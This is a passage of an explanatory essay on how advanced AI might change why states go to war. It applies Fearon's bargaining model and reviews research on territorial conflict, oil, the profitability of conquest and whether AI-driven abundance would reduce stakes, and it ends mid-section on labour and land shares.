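# Could advanced AI change why states go to war?

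## How a decision to go to war is modelled

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change why states go to war, but researchers disagree about how. Some expect it to remove reasons for war, because growth would make scarce goods plentiful and leaders with better information would misjudge their rivals less often. Others expect it to add reasons, because machines would make war cheaper to wage, or because a state that sees a rival about to pull far ahead may attack while it still can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out both possibilities in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and worry more about the dangers. Four researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined six ways in which AI might help start the next big war and judged them unlikely to trigger one directly.

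These forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different parts of a decision. AI could make land less valuable and armies cheaper at the same time, and the net effect would depend on which change matters more. Political scientists have a simple model of the choice between fighting and settling that helps with this comparison, and much of the writing on AI and war borrows from it.

Many of the claims are about AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person at nearly all of them. In late 2026, AI is strongest at work done on a computer, especially programming. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents, which write software largely on their own, already play a crucial role in building new AI systems. They add that many people now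 expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has arrived.

### Wars between states and civil wars

The model deals with wars between states, which make up a small share of the world's armed conflicts. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a project that counts conflicts and their dead, recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 with a government on at least one side. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and the most since the series began in 1946. The other 57 were between a government and rebels in its own country, according to Bartlett's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

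The eight interstate conflicts were Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's separate conflicts in Syria and in Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. Including the last uses the word "state" somewhat loosely. The war between Russia and Ukraine was by far the deadliest of the year, with at least 94,700 battle deaths, about 62 per cent of the world total. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts, civil and interstate together, passed 1,000 battle deaths, Uppsala's threshold for a war.

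Therése Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, told Bartlett that no single policy or political leader explains the roughly decade-long rise in conflicts between states. The researchers expect 2026 to be no more peaceful.

### Why war is a puzzle

Suppose two states fight over a province. When the war ends, one of them holds it or they have divided it, and both have lost lives and money. Both would have been better off if they had agreed to the same division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made this the central question about war: what stops two states from reaching such a deal before they fight, when both know that fighting will be costly?

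If a state expects to gain more from a war than it would lose, its rival can usually offer it the same gain without fighting and avoid its own losses from the war. Many familiar explanations, such as the fact that no world government prevents states from attacking or that a state may expect a net gain, therefore don't explain why states fight instead of settling.

In the model, two states dispute a *stake* of value V, such as territory, a resource or control of a government. War is a costly lottery in which state A wins the whole stake with probability p and state B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount C_A and B an amount C_B, whoever wins. On average, then, war is worth pV − C_A to state A and (1 − p)V − C_B to state B.

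Now suppose a settlement gives A a share x of the stake and leaves the rest to B. A prefers the settlement to war if xV is more than pV − C_A. B prefers it if (1 − x)V is more than (1 − p)V − C_B. Dividing by V and putting the two conditions together gives

p − C_A/V < x < p + C_B/V

Every share between these limits is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and together these settlements form the *bargaining range*. Its width is (C_A + C_B)/V, the total cost of the war as a fraction of the stake, so the range exists whenever war has any cost.

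Fearon's illustration serves as the base case. Two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less than $30. Any split that gives one player between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting.

The result depends on only three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; if they dislike risk, the range gets wider. Third, the stake can be divided, if necessary with side payments.

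### Changing one number at a time

| Case | Stake | A's chance of winning | Cost to each side | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 50% | 20 | 30–70% |
| Cheaper war | 100 | 50% | 5 | 45–55% |
| Smaller stake | 40 | 50% | 20 | 0–100% |
| Stronger state A | 100 | 70% | 20 | 50–90% |

Lower costs of fighting narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, because each side can hold out for nearly what it expects to win. A smaller stake widens the range. If the stake is 40 and fighting costs a state 20, a state with an even chance of winning does no worse by accepting an offer of nothing than by going to war. Fearon combines the two effects in one number by measuring costs relative to the stake, so in his notation two states with little to gain from each other have high costs of war even if neither expects much damage. For questions about AI, it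 helps to keep the stake and the costs separate, since AI might change both.

A shift in power moves the range without changing its width. When A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, A would rather fight than keep a 40 per cent share of the stake, which it accepted in the base case. But B would rather give A as much as 90 per cent than fight. A should therefore get a better deal, and war follows only if the two fail to agree on one.

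The same holds when war costs little. A range from 45 to 55 per cent still contains plenty of settlements, and neither side has a reason in the model to refuse them. But a narrower range leaves less room for error. Suppose each side slightly overestimates its chance of winning, putting it at 60 per cent. In the base case each then insists on at least 40 per cent of the stake, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. If war costs each side only 5, each insists on at least 55 per cent, and no split will satisfy both. In general, the two estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent and still leave a range of acceptable settlements, so long as the excess is below (C_A + C_B)/V, which is 40 percentage points in the base case and 10 in the low-cost case.

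### Why bargaining fails

Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate of who would win a war. A disagreement between rational states must therefore come from *private information*, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve but its rival does not.

Rival states could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and a state that reveals its war plan may ruin the plan. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such warnings, and three days earlier its foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

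Japan had the opposite difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew far more than they did about the Japanese army's recent reforms and Russian weaknesses in the region, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise but could not convince the Russians of its strength. They had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the plan would have given away the advantage of surprise.

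A government can make a warning believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its reputation. These signals work because they are risky, so they can also cause the war they were meant to prevent.

This kind of uncertainty is more likely to lead to war when the state making demands has low costs of fighting. In an invented example, the stake is again 100 and the odds are even. B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30. Only B knows which, and A thinks both equally likely. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 80, B will accept if its costs are high and fight if they are low. When war would cost A 20, demanding 80 is worth 55 to A on average (half of 80 plus half of 30), so A demands 60 and there is peace. When war would cost A only 5, demanding 80 is worth 62.5, so A does so and accepts an even chance of war. Fearon proves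 a general version of this result. Under broad conditions, a state that cannot learn its rival's costs, and whose own costs are low enough, does best with a demand that carries some risk of war.

Bargaining can also fail when nobody hides anything. In a *commitment problem*, a settlement fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The most important example is *preventive war*, a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A rising state would promise to behave well in return for being left alone, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger. The larger the expected shift in power and the less destructive the war, the more tempted its rival is to strike first. Fearon adds that the declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms a stronger rival could dictate, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried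 about the growth of Russian power in this way. A Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever it had said.

A *preemptive attack* is a first strike made because an enemy attack seems imminent. The danger is hours or days away, rather than years away as in preventive war. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With nobody to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. If whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, an attacker in the base case, where war costs 20, can expect 60 less 20, or 40. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 will then hold. If war costs only 5, an attacker can expect 55. The two sides cannot both get that much out of 100,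 so under any peaceful split at least one of them would gain by a surprise attack.

Fearon doubts that wars often start from a first-strike advantage alone. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

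The weakest of the explanations is that some stakes, such as a throne or a holy place, seem impossible to divide. States can pay each other, trade one issue against another or even draw lots, and when they refuse to, domestic politics is usually the reason. A stake may also look indivisible because gaining part of it would help a state take the rest. Finland refused to hand Stalin a few small islands in 1939 largely because it did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Powell (2006) argues that all disputes over seemingly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

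*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that these conditions are necessary for war but argues that they are not sufficient, so why one particular crisis ended in war is almost as hard to explain as why a coin landed heads. If that is right, the most anyone can sensibly claim about AI is that it would change the odds of war.

### Causes outside the model

The model treats each state as a single person who reasons well. Real governments fall short on both counts.

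Leaders can misjudge how a war will go. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists attackers who expected a quick victory, often because of new technology, and did not get one: Germany with its railways in 1914, Hitler in the Soviet Union in 1941, the United States with its precision weapons in Iraq in 2003, and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. It warns that a partial lead in AI could encourage the same mistake. The cases were picked to make a point, and the commentary notes that some quick victories do happen, so the list cannot show how often new technology misleads. Fearon gives another reason to doubt that leaders reason as the model assumes. If they did, an opponent's refusal to back down should make them less sure of winning, but he knew of no clear case of this in the record of any crisis. He suggests that plain errors of reasoning may cause more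 disagreements about military strength than secrets do.

Leaders may also order a war whose costs fall on other people. Fearon considers this very important in practice and leaves it out only to simplify the problem. If it were included, C_A would be the cost to the leader, which can be far smaller than the cost to the country.

### Where AI would enter

Each claim about AI and war is a claim about one or more of these parts.

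The hopeful view starts with the size of the *stake*. As Rendall and colleagues describe this view, scarcity may largely disappear as a source of conflict if AI makes goods abundant. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that goes through Fearon's causes of war one by one, suggests that AI could also create new stakes, for example if one country wants to stop everyone from building powerful AI while another insists on building it.

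Claims about *costs* and about the *chance of winning* mostly concern weapons. Two of RAND's six pathways belong here, since AI might reduce the human and material losses from aggression or give one state an advantage that tempts it to use force. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. He also expects that nuclear weapons will still make invading a nuclear-armed state ruinous, even for an attacker with AGI.

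In the same volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about *private information*. Kreps thinks AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival will interpret their moves, and that the main danger lies in the uncertain years before AGI arrives. Brundage thinks the danger is racing through those years. Much depends on how visible AI progress is to outsiders. Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress at least roughly, through published tests and the size of computing facilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

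The most serious claims are about *commitment*. If a state is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, those rivals have little reason to trust its promises about what it will do afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies this problem by reversing Fearon's and Powell's models. In its games, the leading state tries to show that it would respect its rival's sovereignty, but the rival cannot tell whether it is sincere. AI might also make commitments easier to trust. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that a trusted AI system might one day act as the neutral judge that treaties between great powers have always lacked, though it concedes that this is a long way off.

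| Part of the decision | AI could make war less likely if | AI could make war more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | land and resources lose value | states quarrel over AI itself |
| Costs | attackers suffer heavier losses | machines take the place of soldiers |
| Chance of winning | defenders gain more than attackers | one state gains a large edge |
| Private information | rivals can see each other's strength | strength lies in software nobody can count |
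| Commitment | AI can check or enforce a treaty | a state fears the terms a stronger rival will set |
| Leaders' judgement | advice corrects human bias | advice is wrong or too hawkish |
| Leaders' own interests | voters get better tools to hold leaders to account | leaders use a foreign war to distract from unrest at home |

Changes in some of the rows (the stake, the costs and the odds) alter which deals both sides would accept, but none of these changes is enough to start a war between well-informed states that can keep their promises. Someone who argues that AI will cause wars by lowering their costs therefore also needs to explain why the two sides would fail to reach a deal that is still available.

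AI's effects can also cancel out. Suppose AI makes goods more abundant, which cuts the value of the stake from 100 to 40, and cheap autonomous weapons cut the cost of fighting from 20 to 8. The cost is still a fifth of the stake, so the bargaining range still runs from 30 to 70 per cent.

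## What states have fought over, and whether conquest has paid

In practice, the stake that the bargaining model represents as a number has usually been land. According to *Territorial issues and international conflict*, territorial issues account for more disputes and wars than any other type of issue, and disputes over them escalate at a higher rate. The political scientist John Vasquez regrouped an older list of the issues behind wars since 1648 and found that roughly four-fifths or more of the wars in every period involved a territorial issue.

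That count could mean only that neighbours have many borders to quarrel over. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, therefore compared how often different kinds of dispute end in war. They used records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and separated disputes over land from disputes over a rival's policies or regime. Disputes over land were generally more likely to end in war. The comparison controlled for whether the states were major or minor powers and whether the dispute came before or after the end of the Second World War.

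Findings like this rest on few wars and imperfect records. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, has only 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked it and found that more than 30 per cent of the entries needed correcting on a basic point, such as who took part, who started the war or how it ended. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because governments that already distrust each other have more reason to press a border claim.

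### Why land matters

Land can be valuable for its farms, mines, ports or taxpayers, or because it would help a state fight a later war. The Golan Heights, for example, which Israel took from Syria in 1967, overlook farms and towns in northern Israel. A state that gives up such land makes its rival stronger in any later war, as Finland feared would happen if it gave up its islands in 1939.

People can also value land as part of their homeland or because members of their nation live there. Paul Hensel's Issue Correlates of War project, which lists more than 800 territorial claims since 1816, records both practical value, such as resources and location, and symbolic value, such as ethnic ties. Hensel and Sara Mitchell found that claims to land with high symbolic value were more likely to turn violent. Most contested places have several kinds of value. Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from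 France in 1871, had iron ore, fortresses and a population that both countries considered their own. No statistical method can determine how much each contributed to two later wars.

### Oil

Oil is a good test of the economic motive because it is valuable and its location is known. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner reasoned that a war often moves a border only a limited distance. An attacker can therefore capture an oilfield just across the border with a modest advance, but can take one deep inside the country only if the country's defences collapse. The researchers measured how far oilfields lay from the border in about 600 pairs of neighbouring countries after the Second World War.

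When one country had oil very close to the border and the other had none, conflict was three to four times as likely as when neither had oil. If the oil was far from the border, it made no clear difference. When both countries had oil, conflict was more likely if one country's fields were near the border and the other's were far away, because then only one side had much to lose from a small shift in the front line. This comparison is convincing because geology determines where oil is, although governments decide where to look for it and sometimes where to draw the border.

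*The Oil Wars Myth* (Emily Meierding, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Meierding examined about a century of conflicts in places with oil and found that states hardly ever start a major war to seize it. An invader may wreck the wells, the local population may sabotage them, other governments may punish the aggressor, and oil companies may refuse to invest in stolen fields. Japan seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and Germany drove towards the Caucasus, because they needed fuel for large wars they were already fighting. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the hardest case for her argument. She attributes it mainly to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States was trying to bring him down, but Kuwait's oil was plainly part of what made the country worth taking.

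Jeff Colgan's work explains much of the difference. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), he linked between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil. He identified eight ways oil leads to war, and fighting to own the oil is only one of them. Oil money can pay for weapons or for rebels in a neighbouring country. It can also free a leader from having to please taxpayers, which Colgan found especially dangerous in states whose leaders had come to power by revolution, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

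The three results are compatible because they measure different things. Caselli and his co-authors counted uses of force, including clashes far too small to be wars. Clashes are unlikely to begin with, so making them three or four times as likely still leaves very few major wars. Meierding looked only for wars fought mainly for oil, while Colgan counted wars in which oil played any part, including wars over something else. Oil near a border seems to make fighting more likely, but the evidence that states launch large invasions to get it is weak, partly because a government that needs oil can usually buy it.

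### Whether conquest pays

Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern state could not get rich by conquest. A conqueror who annexed a province would have to leave its farms and factories with their owners, so the citizens of the conquering country would gain nothing. If he confiscated them, he would ruin the trade and credit his own economy depended on. In Angell's example, a German army that looted the Bank of England would set off a financial panic that reached Berlin. The First World War began four years later and damaged the book's reputation, but governments could still attempt conquest even if Angell was right that it would not pay.

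Later scholars reached the same conclusion for a different reason. They argued that modern populations are nationalistic, so an occupier would face strikes, sabotage and armed resistance, and would spend more on holding the country than it could extract from it.

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested this against twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies: Germany's in the two world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless occupiers could repress opposition and make the defeated society work for them. Where an occupation brought in little, as in Belgium during the First World War, he blamed the occupier's lack of ruthlessness. Some features of industrial societies even help the occupier. Few people grow their own food, so the occupier can force them to work or starve, and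 good roads and telephones help the police as well as rebels.

Occupied France is the most striking case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) lists France's payments to Germany year by year.

| Year | French payments to Germany, as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
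| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. By comparison, France paid an indemnity of about 25 per cent of one year's GDP after losing to Prussia in 1871. The shares in the table are somewhat too high because the GDP figures miss a large black market, but the shares also leave out what German forces looted, mostly in 1940.

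Germany needed little violence to collect the money. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the "costs of occupation", far more than the occupation cost, and the French central bank credited the sum to a German account. German buyers used these francs to pay French firms for goods. They also benefited from an exchange rate that overvalued the German currency by about half. The Vichy government raised the money in roughly equal parts through taxes, borrowing and printing francs. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments alone were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. The revenue Germany drew from all the countries it occupied equalled about 40 per cent of what it raised through its own taxes, and more than two-fifths of that revenue came from France.

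Victors' ability to extract wealth from a defeated country depended on controlling its territory. After the First World War, the Allies set Germany's reparations at 83 per cent of its annual GDP, but Germany defaulted, and it borrowed more from abroad than it ever repaid.

Liberman asked a narrower question than his title suggests. He left out the cost of the war itself and the sanctions or attacks that conquest may provoke from other states, and he accepted that conquest usually loses money once these are included. His evidence therefore concerns the value of what a conqueror seizes, which can be large without being worth a war. It does undermine the idea that an industrial country has nothing worth seizing. If such a country can be plundered, then peace depends on the costs and risks of attacking it.

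Brooks (1999) criticizes this evidence in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. Liberman could study only countries that had lost, and the qualities that make a country easy to defeat may also make it easy to exploit. France fell in six weeks in 1940, but Britain, which fought on, might have been far harder to run at a profit.

The one case after 1945 also fits badly. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but got little from its other satellites, and later it subsidised them. By one estimate, the whole Soviet empire cost 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, and nearly two-thirds of that went to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the subsidy at $17 billion a year. Liberman countered that the satellites' armies were worth more to Moscow than the subsidy. Brooks doubts this, because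 Soviet troops had invaded two of those countries to keep them under control.

### Wealth that is harder to seize

Brooks accepts that an occupier can suppress resistance, but he argues that conquering the richest countries would now bring in less even if nobody resisted, because of how they earn their money.

In an economy based on knowledge, much of the wealth is in people's skills. A conqueror can carry off grain and machinery, and the Soviet Union took German scientists after 1945, but no state can carry off a whole workforce. Many modern machines are of little use without the people trained to run them. Some skilled workers would flee, although a quick invader could close the borders first.

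Such an economy also needs investors who will risk money on new ideas. They invest if they trust the government not to confiscate the returns, but an occupying army can't credibly promise this because no court or election restrains it. The same kind of commitment problem that causes wars therefore makes the conquered economy less valuable. The conqueror could invest its own capital there, but then it would have less to invest at home.

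Production has also spread across borders. If a car's engine comes from one country, its electronics from a second and its design from a third, whoever conquers one of them gets only part of an industry. In 1914 only 8 per cent of the world's foreign direct investment, which includes factories that firms own abroad, was in Western Europe, compared with 43 per cent in 1993. Angell wrote about trade and finance because rich countries had few multinational factories at the time.

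Liberman and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera disagreed about whether information technology makes it harder to profit from conquest. Van Evera thought that a modern economy needs free access to computers, foreign publications and travel, which an occupier would have to ban to keep control. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and databases help the police more than the resistance. Brooks agrees with Liberman on this point, so he bases his argument on skills, investment and production.

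No one has tested that case directly, because no state has conquered a country of this kind since these changes took place. Brooks derives his conclusion from economic reasoning and says that none of his arguments is decisive alone. He also limits it to the most advanced countries. An oilfield or a copper mine can't be moved and needs relatively few workers, so his argument hardly applies to a small country that depends on minerals.

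### Do richer economies fight less?

*The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke's statistical study of pairs of states since 1950, argues that conquest has become less profitable for modern economies and that their behavior reflects this. Gartzke reasoned that rich states gain little from seizing land because it is cheaper to buy what the land produces. They can still fight over other governments' policies, but he expected them to do so less often when their interests are similar. He also argued that open financial markets help states settle such disputes, because a leader's threat is more believable when it visibly drives investors away. After accounting for wealth, shared interests and financial openness, Gartzke found that democracy no longer explained which states stayed at peace with each other.

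That last claim drew the most criticism, since peace between democracies is among the best-known findings in the field. Allan Dafoe reran the analysis in 2011 and concluded that the result depended on questionable statistical choices, and that with different choices democracy was still associated with peace. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because investors avoid countries that seem likely to fight. And Gartzke judged how similar states' interests were by their votes at the United Nations, which may show only that friendly governments vote alike. These criticisms do not refute his point about land, but his study does not test that point separately.

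*Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon 2019) found that states that live mainly from land rents, meaning income from owning land and what lies under it, seek more territory than states that live mainly from making goods and providing services. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues 2020) attributes the long decline of conquest for profit to more states coming to live from production. It uses the same difference between states to explain why some still have a strong economic motive to take land.

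States that depend on land also tend to be poorer and less democratic, so part of the pattern may have other causes. A state can also have a motive for conquest but lack the means, as Kuwait and Qatar do despite their dependence on oil and gas. Still, this is the most direct evidence that how much a government wants territory depends on how its country makes its money.

### The decline of large conquests since 1945

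Mark Zacher calculated in 2001 that territory changed hands in about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 and about 30 per cent of those after. He and others concluded that conquest had almost died out by the mid-1970s.

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) gathered fuller data and found that this is only partly true. Attempts to conquer a whole state did become rare, but attempts to take part of one remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. The method changed most. Before 1945, a state typically started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, states have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a strategy known as a *fait accompli*. Attackers prefer places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

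This can work because a small piece of territory may not be worth a war to its owner. The attacker has to guess how much the owner will tolerate and sometimes guesses wrong. Argentina's military government took the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting Britain to send a fleet. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, and India fought for two months to get them back.

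Threats alone rarely win land. According to an earlier count by Altman, quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to hand territory over.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnic ties of its people can explain most attempts to seize territory since 1945. They suggest that those responsible often want to be seen taking territory, and that many attempts begin with officers who hope to advance their careers. This qualifies the findings on oil and land rents, which come from studies comparing how likely conflict is in different places. Economic value can make conflict more likely where it is present and still play no part in most cases.

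Scholars disagree about why large conquests declined. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) credits a norm, a shared rule that states may not take each other's land by force. It notes that even the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which overthrew governments, left the borders in place. Altman objects that such a rule should have stopped small seizures too, and those have not declined. He thinks states seem to avoid aggression that is likely to lead to war, and that conquest declined because war did, not the other way around. Scholars also disagree about when the change began. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, examines cases of non-conquest among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century, long before the United Nations existed.

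Nuclear weapons appeared around the time conquest declined, and they made large attacks on their owners extremely dangerous. But most states have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them, and these states have also mostly stopped trying to conquer each other. Trade and dispersed production could explain restraint among rich countries. They explain less in regions where states trade little with their neighbours, and heavy trade did not prevent war in 1914.

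Nationalism makes foreigners harder to rule, as France and the United States learned in Vietnam and the Soviet Union learned in Afghanistan. It would also explain why modern attackers prefer almost empty land, but so would Altman's explanation that taking such places is less likely to provoke a war. All of these changes grew stronger in the decades after 1945, so there are few chances to test one without the others. They could also have worked together, with each making a large conquest somewhat harder or less rewarding.

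Small seizures have continued. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and attributes many of the wars since 1945 to a fait accompli that went wrong. Several of the eight interstate conflicts that Uppsala University recorded for 2025 also involved disputes over land. Thailand and Cambodia fought over parts of their border and the old temples along it, and India and Pakistan clashed after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, which both countries claim. Israel and Iran, by contrast, share no border and do not claim each other's land.

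Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the major exception to the trend, because it began as an attempt to take an entire country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be more tempted by wars of conquest if Russia keeps some of the land, especially if other governments recognise it as Russian. A government that studies the war will also see how much Russia has lost in taking the land it holds.

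## Whether AI would make land and resources less worth fighting for

The hope that AI will remove the economic reasons for conquest rests on four claims. AI will raise output enormously. Cheap energy, recycling and substitutes will then ease shortages of land and materials. One more province or oilfield will matter less to a country that already has plenty, and a rich country will have more to lose in a war. In the bargaining model, smaller stakes and greater losses from fighting both widen the range of peaceful deals.

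AI could also make land and resources more worth fighting for. If machines can do most work, a shortage of workers no longer limits production, and more of a country's income may come from things an army can occupy, such as mines, power stations and chip plants.

### The argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), as he had in a 2018 talk, that AI could make resources less worth fighting for. He starts with two actors dividing a fixed amount of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses, and then lets the total grow. He assumes that doubling an actor's resources is worth the same to it however rich it already is, which economists call logarithmic utility. If the total grows by half, each actor still has a strong reason to fight for 90 per cent of it instead of 50. If it grows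 a thousandfold, either actor would be vastly better off than before with half, and Drexler expects the further gain from holding 90 per cent to look small by comparison.

With logarithmic utility, going from 50 to 90 per cent of all resources is worth the same to an actor whatever the total is, because it always multiplies the actor's resources by 1.8. Growth matters because both sides could lose it by fighting. Suppose an actor that now holds half could take 90 per cent by force, but with some risk that the fighting prevents the growth and leaves it with what it has today. Force is the better choice if that risk is below 59 per cent when the expected growth is 50 per cent, but only if it is below about 8 per cent when the expected growth is a thousandfold.

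The argument is therefore strongest before the growth arrives, while a war could still prevent it. Drexler adds that leaders must see the expansion coming and treat it as one big decision, because a long series of small decisions would not have the same effect. Once two countries are rich and their growth is secure, logarithmic utility implies that they have as much reason as before to quarrel over how to divide the wealth. Drexler, however, thinks that people care more about doubling a modest income than about doubling a fortune. If governments share that preference, becoming rich would make them less eager for more wealth.

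William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the Forethought institute similarly conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that leaders who knew how much they stood to gain might care more about managing the change well and less about getting a slightly larger share. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not take this for granted, since a few people or countries could keep most of the new wealth.

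### How much growth, and how much scarcity

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. They expect that much progress to more than double average incomes, and robots could raise them much further. A doubling alone would give Drexler's argument little support, because in the example above, an actor expecting its resources to double would still choose force at any risk below 46 per cent. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues doubt even the faster pace of growth, because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy.

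Past resource prices give some support to the claim that technology eases shortages. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years, and Simon won. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the prices of valued resources have also been surprisingly stable over the longer run. Some have risen and others have fallen, with no overall upward trend, because extraction methods have improved as demand has grown.

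Land is harder to replace than copper. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that space on Earth will probably gain value as the economy grows and machines multiply, although high prices encourage people to use less of it, for instance by building skyscrapers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects information, design and prediction to become very cheap while land, energy and people's time stay limited.

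Cheap goods can raise or lower land prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a machine-made good, a fixed amount of land and a stock of basic resources that people can use directly or turn into the machine-made good. In the simplest version, total land rent equals the basic resources left after production.

Suppose there are 100 units of these resources and production uses 60, so land rent is 40. Automation then makes production ten times as efficient. If people buy only twice as many goods, production needs 12 units and land rent rises to 88, because people spend what they save on bidding for land. If they buy fifteen times as many goods, production needs 90 units and land rent falls to 10. The result depends on how quickly people have enough of what machines make. Song tests the model with invented numbers, so it can't show which case is more likely,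 but it does show that production can become cheap without making everything plentiful.

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), rejects the idea that AI could end scarcity. He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch, who pointed out in the 1970s that growth cannot increase the supply of some goods. Tyssedal's examples include unspoiled nature, homes in cities, attractive jobs and high status. If people still compete for these, they will still have reasons to misuse powerful AI against each other. His examples mostly concern rivalry within a society, but states also compete for status and for particular places.

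The last of the four claims, that wealth makes states cautious, has better support. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to evidence that war becomes less likely as incomes rise, though it is hard to separate statistically the effect of wealth from that of other things rich countries have in common, as the dispute over Gartzke's findings showed. They argue that as people get richer, they will give up a larger share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss, but wealth also lets states buy more weapons.

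AI could also reduce the economic damage that a war does to a rich country. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which automated mines, farms and factories and cheap solar power let each country supply itself. Trade then restrains governments less, and each prepares for war because it expects the others to regard it as expendable. The scenario is only a sketch, but it complicates the argument that abundance would make war less likely. A country that no longer needs its neighbour's oil has less reason to seize it, but also less to lose if relations break down.

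### When machines do the work

In most rich countries today, workers receive more than half of national income. To see how AI could change that, it helps to use a standard formula for production, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* does. Output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machinery, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each exponent is the share of income that goes to that factor. "Land" here stands for anything that investment cannot increase, including mineral deposits and good sites for power plants.

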